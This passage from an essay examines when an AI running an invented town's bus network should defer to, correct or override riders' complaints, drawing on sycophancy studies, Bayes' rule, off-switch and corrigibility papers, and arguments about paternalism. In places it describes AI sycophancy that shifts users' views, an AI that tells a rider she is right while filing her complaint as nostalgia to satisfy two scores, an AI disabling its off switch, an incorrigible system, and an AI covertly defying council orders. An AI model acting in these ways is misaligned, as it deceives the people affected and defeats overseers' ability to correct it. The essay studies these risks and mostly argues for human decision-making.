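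Systems that seek approval may also change people by agreeing with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which people who talked to sycophantic AI became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In personal conflicts, they became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and the AI as less biased. So if the town asked its riders whether the AI had unduly influenced them, those it had flattered most might be the least likely to say yes.

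The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its interactions with other people than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Its preference for advice from friends and family over the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. Participants in the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before.

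The comparison with the AI seems to have changed, since people's friends hadn't become worse listeners. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. An AI can therefore make people dissatisfied with one thing by offering an easier version of something else, and the resulting complaint may look like a fair report on their friends.

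These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the sycophantic AI made people no less intellectually humble than the neutral AI did. In a separate study, 1,099 participants were no more inclined to blame the other person in a conflict after a single conversation, which fits poorly with the 2025 results. In another study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave the most objective advice.

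Ibrahim and colleagues told their AI to be agreeable rather than training it on users' approval, so their results show how sycophancy affects people but not what causes it. The usual explanation is that people reward it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that support this. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and a comparison of 17 models found that alignment tuning made sycophancy worse.

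Newer evidence complicates this explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on people's preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after an earlier stage, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at the preference data itself and found that people favoured validating answers only slightly, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

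So the town can't assume that its AI will be unbiased just because nobody trained it on rider ratings. It may have learned to please people from the examples its developers chose. A sycophantic AI won't necessarily treat complaints generously, either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also reports that casual objections sway models more than formal criticism does, even when they come with no reasons. A rider who writes "nah, the old one was way better" might sway the AI more than one who sends a careful letter with a table of missed connections.

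None of these experiments tested an AI that had made a change, judged the complaints about it and was scored on the result. Such an AI might have two conflicting incentives. If riders rate their conversations with it, it scores better by agreeing with them. If the town rates it on how many riders have valid complaints, it scores better by judging few complaints valid. It could satisfy both by telling the woman who misses route 12 that she is right, then recording her complaint as nostalgia.

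## How much should a complaint change an AI's estimate of harm?

An AI can treat a complaint about the new bus network as evidence and estimate how much it raises the probability that the network has done lasting harm. If the AI records the complaint as nostalgia, it gives that evidence no weight. To make the estimate, the AI can put numbers on its assumptions and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

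Suppose that before the survey, the AI puts the chance of real harm at 0.30. To keep things simple, the only other possibility is that riders miss what they were used to. If there is harm, the chance that as many as 40% of riders would prefer the old service is 0.8. If there is only habit, it is 0.4. Then

chance of harm, given the complaints = (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

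The complaints affect the estimate only through the ratio of 0.8 to 0.4. If habit produced this many complaints as reliably as harm does, the two figures would be equal and the estimate would stay at 0.30. So even where it is true that "people always complain about change", that justifies leaving the estimate unchanged but not lowering it. The complaints could make the AI more confident in its network only if it believed that harmless changes attract more complaints than harmful ones.

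The AI can then wait a year and update again, starting from 0.46.

| What happens over the year | Chance of this if there is harm | Chance of this if there is only habit | New estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints persist | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Complaints stop | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Complaints stop, but harmed riders also tend to fall silent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the AI allows for harmed riders who stopped complaining because they gave up, found ways to cope or bought a car. A year without complaints leaves the estimate at 0.39, which is still higher than before anyone complained. Continued complaints are also weaker evidence of harm under this assumption. If harmed riders keep complaining only 40% of the time, a year of continued complaints raises the estimate to 0.63 instead of 0.75.

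All these figures are invented, and a real AI would be guessing at most of them. It should at least write down its guesses before the year begins, because afterwards it could choose between 0.3 and 0.6 to get the result it preferred. Writing them down also exposes the common mistake of expecting the year to reassure it whatever happens. That expectation contradicts the AI's own guesses. On the first set of figures, the chance that complaints persist is 0.43, and the average of the two possible results, weighted by likelihood, is still 0.46.

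### Many complaints, and none

The ratio of 2 applies to the overall level of complaints. If the AI applied it separately to each of ten angry letters, it would multiply the odds of harm by 1,024 and become more than 99% sure. That would be right only if the ten riders had formed their opinions independently. If they had all read the same misleading article about the last bus home, their ten letters would be little more evidence of harm than one.

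The usual argument for trusting large numbers is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a big enough majority is almost certain to be right. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that discussion and shared sources of information make votes depend on one another, and that adding voters then helps little. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how little. If *n* people's judgements have a correlation of γ with one another, they are worth about

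n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand people count for about ten, and no number of people can count for more than that.

A crowd that is generally reliable can also be wrong on a particular occasion. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) models this by letting people's competence vary with the situation. In its example, individuals are usually right more often than not, but they can easily face a situation where each has only a 0.375 chance of being right, and a larger crowd is then more likely to be wrong. The first month of a new timetable could be such an occasion, since everyone is learning it at once.

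The AI shouldn't use this argument every time riders agree, though. If 200 people complain because the same bus no longer comes, their complaints have a common cause, but that cause is the harm itself. The AI needs to know whether the riders, if they were wrong, would all be wrong for the same reason. It also has to ask this about the 60% who are content, since they may all have read the same cheerful leaflet from the town.

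Some people rarely complain, even when they are harmed. They may not speak the survey's language, may work nights, or may be young children. Suppose members of such a group complain 10% of the time if the network has harmed them and 5% if it hasn't. One complaint still doubles the odds of harm, raising the estimate from 0.30 to 0.46, just as the survey did. Silence lowers it only to 0.29. The AI therefore learns almost nothing when night-shift cleaners don't complain, and would have to ask them to find out how they are doing.

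### Do AI systems change their minds by the right amount?

An AI could know Bayes' rule and still not apply it when someone disagrees with it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave language models factual questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim was correct in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time, respectively.

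Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also barely changed its answers when given better evidence. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues conclude that anyone who measures sycophancy should also measure whether a model still changes its answer when it should. The tests used exam questions, not complaints about buses, but a town that chose its AI for resisting baseless complaints might find that it also resists sound ones.

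An older experiment suggests that a model is less likely to change its mind when it can see its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, then gave them advice from a supposed second model. Gemma 3, the main model they tested, changed its mind 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. However, the models also gave opposing advice more weight than they should have under Bayes' rule. Today's models may behave differently, but the town could easily have a copy of the AI that has never seen the original plan assess the complaints.

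### The off-switch game

Suppose the AI has a sensible estimate. It must still decide whether to act on it or let people overrule it. Much of the formal work on this question starts from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their game has one robot and one human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan in mind, and it can do one of three things:

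- carry out the plan without asking, which is worth some unknown amount *U* to the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the plan and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human is rational, she allows the plan exactly when *U* isn't negative. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is almost certain that its plan is good, because her decision only removes the cases where *U* is negative. The robot lets her switch it off because it treats her decision as information about what it is trying to achieve.

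A robot has less reason to defer to a human who is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The robot's willingness to defer therefore depends on how unsure it is of its plan and how well the human judges. The researchers warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. They also acknowledge that in their off-switch game the human's decision is the only source of information. An AI that can also learn from sensors on every bus may prefer to disable the switch, study the riders and then decide for itself.

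*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) considers a human who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to work out what she cares about, then does what seems best by that standard. If the second robot models her accurately, it does at least as well as the first, and better unless she is perfectly rational. It gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one.

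This result depends on the AI having an accurate picture of what people might care about, so it doesn't give the AI a general licence to ignore the bus riders. In simulations, a robot whose list of things people might care about was too short obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot with irrelevant extra items on its list erred towards obedience and still did well in the end. Suppose the AI's list contains journey times, fares and waiting, but not company. If a rider prefers the slower route 12 because her neighbours take it, it will seem to the AI that she can't tell which route is faster.

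Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch this. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first one it heard. For a robot of the right kind, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, something is probably missing from the robot's list, and it should go on obeying. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

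### How often would people have to be wrong?

Suppose the AI wants to extend its new routes to the night buses. It thinks there is a 0.9 chance that this is a good change, worth +10 to the town, and a 0.1 chance that it is a bad one, worth −20. Leaving the night buses alone is worth 0. If the AI acts alone, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

Alternatively, it can put the plan to the town and do as people say. Let *e* be the chance that people misjudge it, by rejecting a good change or accepting a bad one. Deferring is then worth

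0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

If people never err, deferring is worth 9, because they block the change whenever it is bad. Deferring is still better as long as *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

Suppose the AI is overconfident and the true chance that the change is good is 0.7. Acting alone is then worth 1 and deferring is worth 7 − 13e, so deferring is better as long as *e* is below 0.46. (This figure is unrelated to the 0.46 estimate of harm after the survey.) If people are wrong 30% of the time, the AI will calculate that deferring is worth 5.7 and acting alone is worth 7, so it will act alone. But deferring is actually worth 3.1 and acting alone 1.

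Consulting people without promising to obey them doesn't solve this. With the same figures, if the town says no, the AI will still be 79% sure that the change is good and will go ahead. It should be 50% sure, and at 50% the change has an expected value of −5.

The threshold also depends on the stakes and on what it costs to ask:

| Case | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring wins if *e* is below |
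|---|---|---|---|
| As the AI sees it | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| The true chance of a good change is 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| As the AI sees it, but a bad change costs 60 | 3 | 9 − 15e | 0.40 |
| As the AI sees it, but holding a vote costs 1 | 7 | 8 − 11e | 0.09 |

A change that is hard to reverse, such as selling the depot, belongs in the third row, where the AI should tolerate much more human error before it decides alone.

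### What later work disputes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the general formula behind this kind of calculation, which works for any beliefs the robot may have and lets the two kinds of mistake have different rates. With the AI's own figures for the night buses, deferring wins if

9 × (rate of rejecting good changes) + 2 × (rate of accepting bad ones) < 2.

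People could accept half of all bad changes and deferring would still win, provided they rejected fewer than one good change in nine.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of human error can be enough to make an AI act without asking. In one example, an AI assistant is 90% sure that Alice will like an expensive hotel, and the most she could lose is small compared with what she could gain. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, the assistant does best to book without asking. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable for an assistant whose starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make AI safe without anyone having to get those beliefs exactly right, and once people can err, safety depends on those beliefs again. The same reasoning could lead an AI to fix the climate without asking anyone, even if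 a side effect was to turn the sky permanently orange.

A related objection is that the AI's errors may be built in. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a programming mistake that reverses a sign in its account of what people value. A faulty system has no reason to obey a shutdown order, and the occasional loss of 50 units of value outweighs everything people could gain from the system when it works. Forcing the system to obey the order, whatever it believes, makes it worth having again, unless it can avoid reaching the point at which people could give that order.

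The AI may also know things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that will delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average result is worth 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it asks only about code for the newer version, which could crash her computer, and runs code for the older version without asking, since at worst that code fails harmlessly. So an AI can have good reason not to defer to a person, even one who never makes a mistake.

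This is the best argument for letting the town's AI decide some things alone, but it has an obvious limit. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI can tell people everything it knows, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to them. An AI that has trip data for the whole town can publish it. (Partial explanations are less dependable. In some of their examples, telling people a little more makes it best for the AI to defer less.)

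More recent papers mostly extend the framework. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers repeated choices between acting and asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as one case of a wider game with humans who make mistakes.

### Adaptation and nostalgia are claims about *e*

When the AI says that riders are nostalgic, or biased towards what already exists, it is claiming that they often reject good changes. A philosopher who says that Jayamma had adapted to her wages is claiming instead that people often accept bad conditions. Both claims are about *e*, but they belong to different terms in the formula above, so evidence that people accept bad conditions is not evidence that they reject good changes.

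"They will get used to it" is a claim about *e* only if riders' later acceptance shows that they were wrong to object. But riders could come to accept it out of habit alone, even if they were right to object.

To justify extending the night routes over the town's objections, the AI has to show that people get decisions like this one wrong more than 18% of the time, and that its own figure of 0.9 is sound. Showing that people sometimes remember the past too kindly isn't enough. If the 0.9 should have been 0.7, the AI has to show that people get such decisions wrong nearly half the time.

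The AI can't estimate *e*, the rate at which people are wrong, from the complaints alone. Suppose the town has voted on ten of the AI's earlier proposals and rejected four. The AI thought all ten were good, so it concludes that people are wrong 40% of the time. But the votes would be the same if three of the rejected proposals were bad and the other seven were good, in which case people were wrong once and the AI was wrong three times.

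Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of how the person makes mistakes. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "she wants the old bus and chooses well" is about as simple as "she wants the new bus and reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants". Observers have to assume what counts as a mistake, because they can't derive it from behaviour. The AI can still estimate *e* for questions that records can settle, but these don't include whether the old bus was better.

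### Has she changed her mind, or is it noise?

One might hope to measure *e* by asking people the same question twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did something close to this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 of the 1,410 participants, those who passed the attention checks and finished at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

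On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Some also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were.

They then sorted people by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. The 147 who were stable on both relied more and more on whichever factor they considered most important, which might mean that they had worked out what they thought, or that they were tired. The 153 who were unstable on both kept changing how much weight they gave to different factors. AI models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one, depending on the method,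 and their predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

The range of 6% to 20% should not be read as an estimate of *e*, even though it includes the night-bus threshold of 0.18. A rider with a rosy memory of the old buses can give the same wrong answer every time, and one who changes her answer may have learned something. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't reveal why someone's preferences changed, and they recommend collecting people's reasons too. For example, a rider might prefer the old network in March and the new one in June. If she was distracted in March, the AI should ignore her March answer. If she found a better connection in May, it should use her June answer. If she was just worn out by June, her March answer may be the one to use.

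The participants were laypeople who judged imaginary patients over a few days. Someone who rides a bus every morning for two years has far more time to change her mind for good reasons, and also to get tired of being asked.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives the town a single score, which can hide losers just as the average journey time can. The new night routes would be worth +10 if each of 100 riders gained 0.1, but also if 60 riders gained 0.2 each and 40 cleaners lost 0.05 each. A more accurate *e* doesn't help to decide whether the second outcome is fair to the cleaners.

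Rights don't fit the calculation well either. If disabled riders have a legal right to a stop they can reach, the AI can't override that right just because the total comes out higher when it counts other people's saved minutes. It could give the violation a very large negative score, but somebody would have to choose that score, and large enough gains elsewhere would still outweigh the right.

In the calculation, people's decisions also matter only for their results. This implies that a town should run its own buses only while it does so well enough, and should lose the vote once *e* passes 0.18. Hardly anyone thinks that about elections. People may be entitled to decide how their town works even if they sometimes decide badly, much as a woman may turn down a job that would have suited her. The off-switch game can't represent that entitlement, because its robot defers only when it expects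 deferring to produce a better result.

Finally, no value of *e* justifies discounting the complaint that nobody asked riders before the routes changed, because that complaint isn't a judgement about the network.

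## When may an AI defer to, correct or override a complaint?

A surgeon has no right to operate on a patient who understands the risks and refuses, even if the surgeon is right that the patient needs the operation. Similarly, even if the AI in the invented town could prove that a rider misjudges the new bus network, it would still need something like her consent, a law or a vote before imposing it on her.

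What an AI needs before it may override a complaint depends partly on its reason for doing so. If it keeps the transit network because 60% of riders gain from it, it is asking the other 40% to accept a loss for other people's sake. If it keeps the network because the 40% will be better off too, whatever they think, it is being paternalistic, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Claims about adaptation and nostalgia mostly support paternalistic reasons, because they are claims that the people complaining are wrong about their own lives.

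### For and against paternalism

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She starts from evidence that people reason badly in predictable ways, so they often fail to get what they want. Most smokers want a long life more than they want cigarettes. Conly would let the government ban cigarettes because she thinks a ban serves smokers' aims better than leaving them alone. She would allow a coercive measure only if the choice it prevents conflicts with the person's long-term goals, the measure works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it is the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

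The AI's case for overruling the woman who misses route 12 fails the first condition. She wants the company of her neighbours, and the slow direct bus was a good way to get it. Overruling her for the sake of speed would replace her goal with another. Conly's argument better fits a man who wants above all to reach his dialysis appointments on time and insists on an old bus he wrongly believes was punctual. But the AI could show him the delay logs instead of overruling him.

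In *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known case against paternalism, John Stuart Mill argues that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that choosing for oneself is part of a good life even when one chooses badly. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin adds that a paternalist insults people by replacing their judgement with her own on matters that are theirs to control. Conly replies that we overrate autonomy, and that respecting someone's choices does little to make up for a ruined life.

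Her reply is somewhat persuasive about smoking. But she has in mind a government that voters can remove and courts can restrain. Riders can't vote out the AI, and it has a conflict of interest because it designed the network. The AI can't use her argument without the institutions that make that argument tolerable.

Developers face the same problem when they try to build AI that makes people's lives go better. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue for building such AI but warn that it could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They don't conclude that an AI should satisfy every preference. They distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to hold them to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. Alice consented to guidance, at least at first, when she asked her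 assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, but the bus riders never asked the AI to help them get over their attachment to route 12.

### Who decides which preferences to question?

Amartya Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give this job to the public. Sen doesn't object to lists of essential capabilities, but he has declined to draw up a fixed one like Nussbaum's because he doesn't think a theorist should settle it for everybody without public discussion.

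Discussion can also change what people complain about. Sen notes that people in the Indian state of Kerala live much longer and are better educated than people in the state of Bihar, yet report far more illness. As with the Bengali widows, people's reports are a poor guide to their health. Likewise, if complaints about the buses rise after a public meeting, riders may have learned what a decent service looks like.

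Sunstein argues that a democracy may sometimes act against the preferences people show as consumers. Someone who watches game shows every evening may still vote to fund serious broadcasting, because she is answering a different question when she votes. He also thinks preferences deserve less deference when they result from a lack of options. But he leaves that judgement to citizens, after public argument and within the limits of people's rights.

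On this view, the AI may give the town evidence that some complaints come from habit, and the town decides how much that matters. The town could do this before the complaints arrive. For example, the council could resolve that complaints in the first three months will lead to repairs but not to a reversal.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than try to maximise the satisfaction of everyone's combined preferences. A town might deliberate about such standards. One of their objections to combining preferences is that it confuses people's judgements about particular norms with what they prefer all things considered.

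The town's survey has this fault. A rider may prefer the new network for herself and also think that no cleaner should have to walk home at 3 a.m. If the town asked about the second point separately, it could set a rule that the AI's plans would have to follow, such as a night bus within 500 metres of every large employer. People can disagree about such rules as bitterly as they do about bus routes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this approach as a research agenda rather than a finished method.

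Deliberation also fails for ordinary reasons. The cleaners are asleep or at work when the council meets, and someone who has never had a night bus may not think to ask for one.

### Khader's procedure

Serene Khader wrote for development workers who suspect that someone has settled for too little. She advises them to start by presuming that the person wants to flourish, and so to look for a sensible reason behind a choice that seems harmful. They should then investigate with the person, who knows things about the situation that they don't. If something is wrong, they should usually try to change the person's conditions before trying to change the person's mind.

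Suppose a cleaner who walks home for an hour after her shift says in the survey that she is satisfied with the buses. The AI shouldn't conclude that she is a contented rider or that she has internalised her low status. Someone should ask her why she is satisfied. She might get a lift most nights and enjoy the walk on the others. Or she might say that the town would never run a bus for six people, in which case the town could run one for three months and see whether she takes it. There would be a belief to discuss only if she kept refusing a bus that suited her because she thought cleaners didn't deserve one, and she would still be free to refuse.

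Khader's procedure works for complaints too. An 80-year-old man says he hates the new on-request bus and wants the old one back. An AI that suspects nostalgia would try to reassure him, while one that follows the procedure would presume he has a reason and might find out that he can't book without a smartphone. A telephone booking line would solve this without changing his attitude.

Khader's development workers can spend months getting to know people. An AI could interview every rider in a week, but the way it words its questions could lead them all towards the same answer. The town should at least have people outside the project conduct some of the interviews and compare the results.

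### Correcting without manipulating

Correction gives the AI a lot of influence, even though it leaves the decision with the people affected and so seems like the most modest of the three responses. To correct a complaint fairly, the AI has to separate the part that facts can settle from the part they can't.

Suppose a rider writes, "The last bus used to leave at midnight, and the new network is worse for families." The AI can look up the first claim, and if the last bus left at 11:40 and still does, it should say so. It can also tell her that family trips are now four minutes shorter on average but more often include a change of bus. Whether saving four minutes is worth an extra change with a pushchair is a value judgement. The AI may offer an answer with reasons, but it shouldn't present that answer as a fact.

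Manipulation is harder to define than falsehood because the AI can manipulate people with true statements. It could tell each rider about her one trip that got faster and leave out the three that got slower. Colburn's idea of covert influence provides a useful test, which is whether the message would still work if the rider knew why the AI had chosen it. "We're telling you about your Tuesday trip because it's the only one that improved" wouldn't persuade her. A message that includes all four trips passes the test.

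If the AI could talk a rider into either view by repeating and tailoring its arguments, her agreement is little evidence of which view is right. The AI could limit this problem by giving everyone the same information once, along with a reply from a critic of the network, and then leaving people alone.

People must also be able to correct the AI. If the rider says that the midnight bus did exist and the logs are incomplete, someone has to check. The town could publish a count of how often such checks found the AI wrong. If the count is still zero after a thousand complaints, either the AI is very accurate or the complaints aren't really being checked.

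All this assumes that people can follow the explanation. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a future in which humans "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. If people can't understand a plan, an AI can't correct them about it and can only ask them to trust it. For a bus network, a slightly slower plan that residents can check for themselves may be better than a faster one that nobody can check.

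### What deferring costs

An AI should clearly defer when a choice belongs to the person complaining. If a rider wants the AI to stop sending her trip suggestions, it should stop, even if the suggestions are excellent. But choices about a bus network belong to everyone who uses it, so deferring to some riders means refusing others.

Suppose the town has 1,000 regular riders who each make 500 trips a year, and that the new network saves 60% of them 14 minutes per trip and costs the other 40% 6 minutes. If the AI restores the old network, the 400 riders who lost time get back 20,000 hours a year and the other 600 lose 70,000, a net loss of 50,000 hours, or 50 per rider. The people asking for the old network should know this figure, but it doesn't prove that the AI should refuse, because hours aren't all that matters.

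Restoring the old network can also hurt people who have no part in the argument. By the second year, someone has taken a job she can reach only on the new network, and the cleaners may have a night bus for the first time. If the change back left them stranded, they would have a better-founded complaint than the one the AI deferred to.

The group that complains most may be small. If 30 riders send ten letters each and the 600 who gained send 12 in all, the town receives 300 letters against the network and 12 in favour, though the 300 come from only 3% of riders. People who benefit from a change rarely write in, so an AI that defers to the number of letters gives power to people with spare time and strong feelings. A random sample of riders would correct for that, but it could miss a small group with a severe loss. Three wheelchair users who can no longer reach any stop would be 0.3% of riders,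 and the town should act on their complaint even if everyone else is delighted.

An AI can also defer to a complaint only in part. The woman who misses route 12 might be satisfied if it ran twice each morning. If people complain that nobody asked them, the fitting way to defer is to stop extending the changes and ask, which may not restore any old routes.

### Three cases for overriding

The best case for overriding people for their own good may be something like a vaccine, which has a large, well-tested benefit and which some people fear beforehand but few regret afterwards. But compulsory vaccination isn't purely paternalistic, since it also protects other people. It has also usually involved a lot of human decision-making. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine for a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination. A state law had authorised the local board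 of health to require vaccination, and the man could argue his case in court. In England, Parliament made infant vaccination compulsory in 1853 and, after decades of protest, let conscientious objectors opt out in 1898.

Suppose the town's AI wants to limit buses to 30 km/h because this would prevent most serious injuries, and riders complain that the buses are too slow. The AI could be entirely right, but the council can read the injury figures just as well and can pass a speed limit within weeks. The AI would have a reason to act without the council only if the council couldn't act in time.

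Protecting other people's rights is a stronger reason to override a complaint. If the law entitles disabled riders to a stop they can reach, the AI should keep that stop even if 90% of passengers complain that it slows the bus. This justification doesn't depend on whether those passengers are nostalgic. The AI is applying a decision that legislators made and courts can review, rather than its own view of who deserves what. If the council ordered it to remove the stop, it could refuse to draw up the unlawful timetable and tell the riders and the council why. Refusing openly is very different from secretly running the old timetable against the council's orders.

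The third case is a risk of irreversible loss. Suppose sensors show one evening that a bridge on route 7 may be about to fail. Riders object to the detour, and nobody from the council answers the phone. The AI should divert the buses and keep calling, and an engineer should decide in the morning whether the detour continues. The danger justifies a temporary, reversible measure, but not redrawing the network.

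Irreversibility is often a reason for an AI not to override a complaint. Selling the depot is hard to undo, and so is breaking up a group of neighbours who have shared a bus for 20 years. An AI that cites irreversible losses as a reason to override people must also count the irreversible losses that overriding them would cause.

In each case, a human institution can usually make the decision, leaving the AI to take urgent measures and apply rules that people have already adopted. The institution can be slow, biased or captured by the 30 letter-writers, which is a reason to improve it or appeal to a higher one. These flaws would justify letting the AI decide only if its errors were easier to find and reverse than the institution's, which is doubtful because the AI has a conflict of interest.

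### Trials, opt-outs and fixed review dates

The town often has options between giving in to complaints and ignoring them. For example, it could try the new night routes for a year while keeping the old depot and its drivers.

In the earlier example of the night buses, a good change was worth +10 and a bad one −20. Suppose these values build up evenly over ten years, and a one-year trial reveals whether the change is good or bad. If it is bad, the town reverses it after losing only 2 instead of 20.

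| Chance that the change is good | Permanent change | One-year trial | Most the town should pay to keep the change reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as the AI believes | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.7, if the AI is overconfident | 1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

A trial is worth three times as much if the AI is overconfident, which is exactly when the AI will undervalue it. That is a reason to let someone else decide whether to hold one. (The calculation assumes that the town reads the results correctly, which a year may be too short to guarantee.)

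Stockholm ran a trial to settle a bitter argument over charging drivers to enter the city centre. The charge ran from January to July 2006, and the city held a referendum in September. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but after living with it, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. The charge was no longer running when they voted, so they weren't simply accepting whatever was in place. But even a well-run trial doesn't determine whose votes should count. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most voted no, but the national government brought the charge back in 2007.

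The town should set the review date and the tests before the trial starts. Otherwise the AI can wait until anger has faded, or pick whichever measure improved. The council might decide that the night routes stay only if average waits fall by five minutes, no night worker has to walk more than 500 metres, and most riders in a random sample prefer them. It should also decide what happens if it doesn't act. If the new routes end automatically unless the council renews them, delay no longer helps the AI. A later review, perhaps after three years, could catch slow losses such as the neighbours scattering.

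Someone other than the AI should collect the evidence. A local university, for example, could survey riders and find people who have stopped riding. The AI can supply trip data, as long as outsiders can check it.

Opt-outs work for some changes but not others. The town can keep printed timetables and a ticket window for people who don't want the app, but it can't run a whole network for one person. Low use of a token opt-out is also weak evidence of low demand. If the only remaining route 12 bus leaves at 5:10 a.m., it may run empty even though people still want the route.

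Compensation can help those who still lose. In the example, each of the 400 losers loses 50 hours a year. If they value an hour at €10, that is €500 each, or €200,000 in total. The 600 winners gain about €700,000 by the same measure, enough to cover the losses with €500,000 left over. Economists sometimes consider it enough that winners *could* compensate losers, but a man whose trip is longer is still worse off if he receives nothing. The town could offer the losers free annual passes.

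Money is a poor remedy for some losses. A free pass doesn't give the woman on route 12 her neighbours back, and her salary for life doesn't give Ines back her work on the timetables. The town could invite Ines to design the night routes with the AI, which might come closer to replacing what she lost.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Under this document, Claude should respect a user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview." If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a problem fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then do as she asks. It should also care about her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

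This guidance covers Alice's lunch much better than the buses, because route 12 is not within any single rider's purview. The constitution also distinguishes between those Claude acts for and third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. If the town council deploys the AI, the council is the operator, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to let operators make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. Riders are third parties, though one who writes in may be a user.

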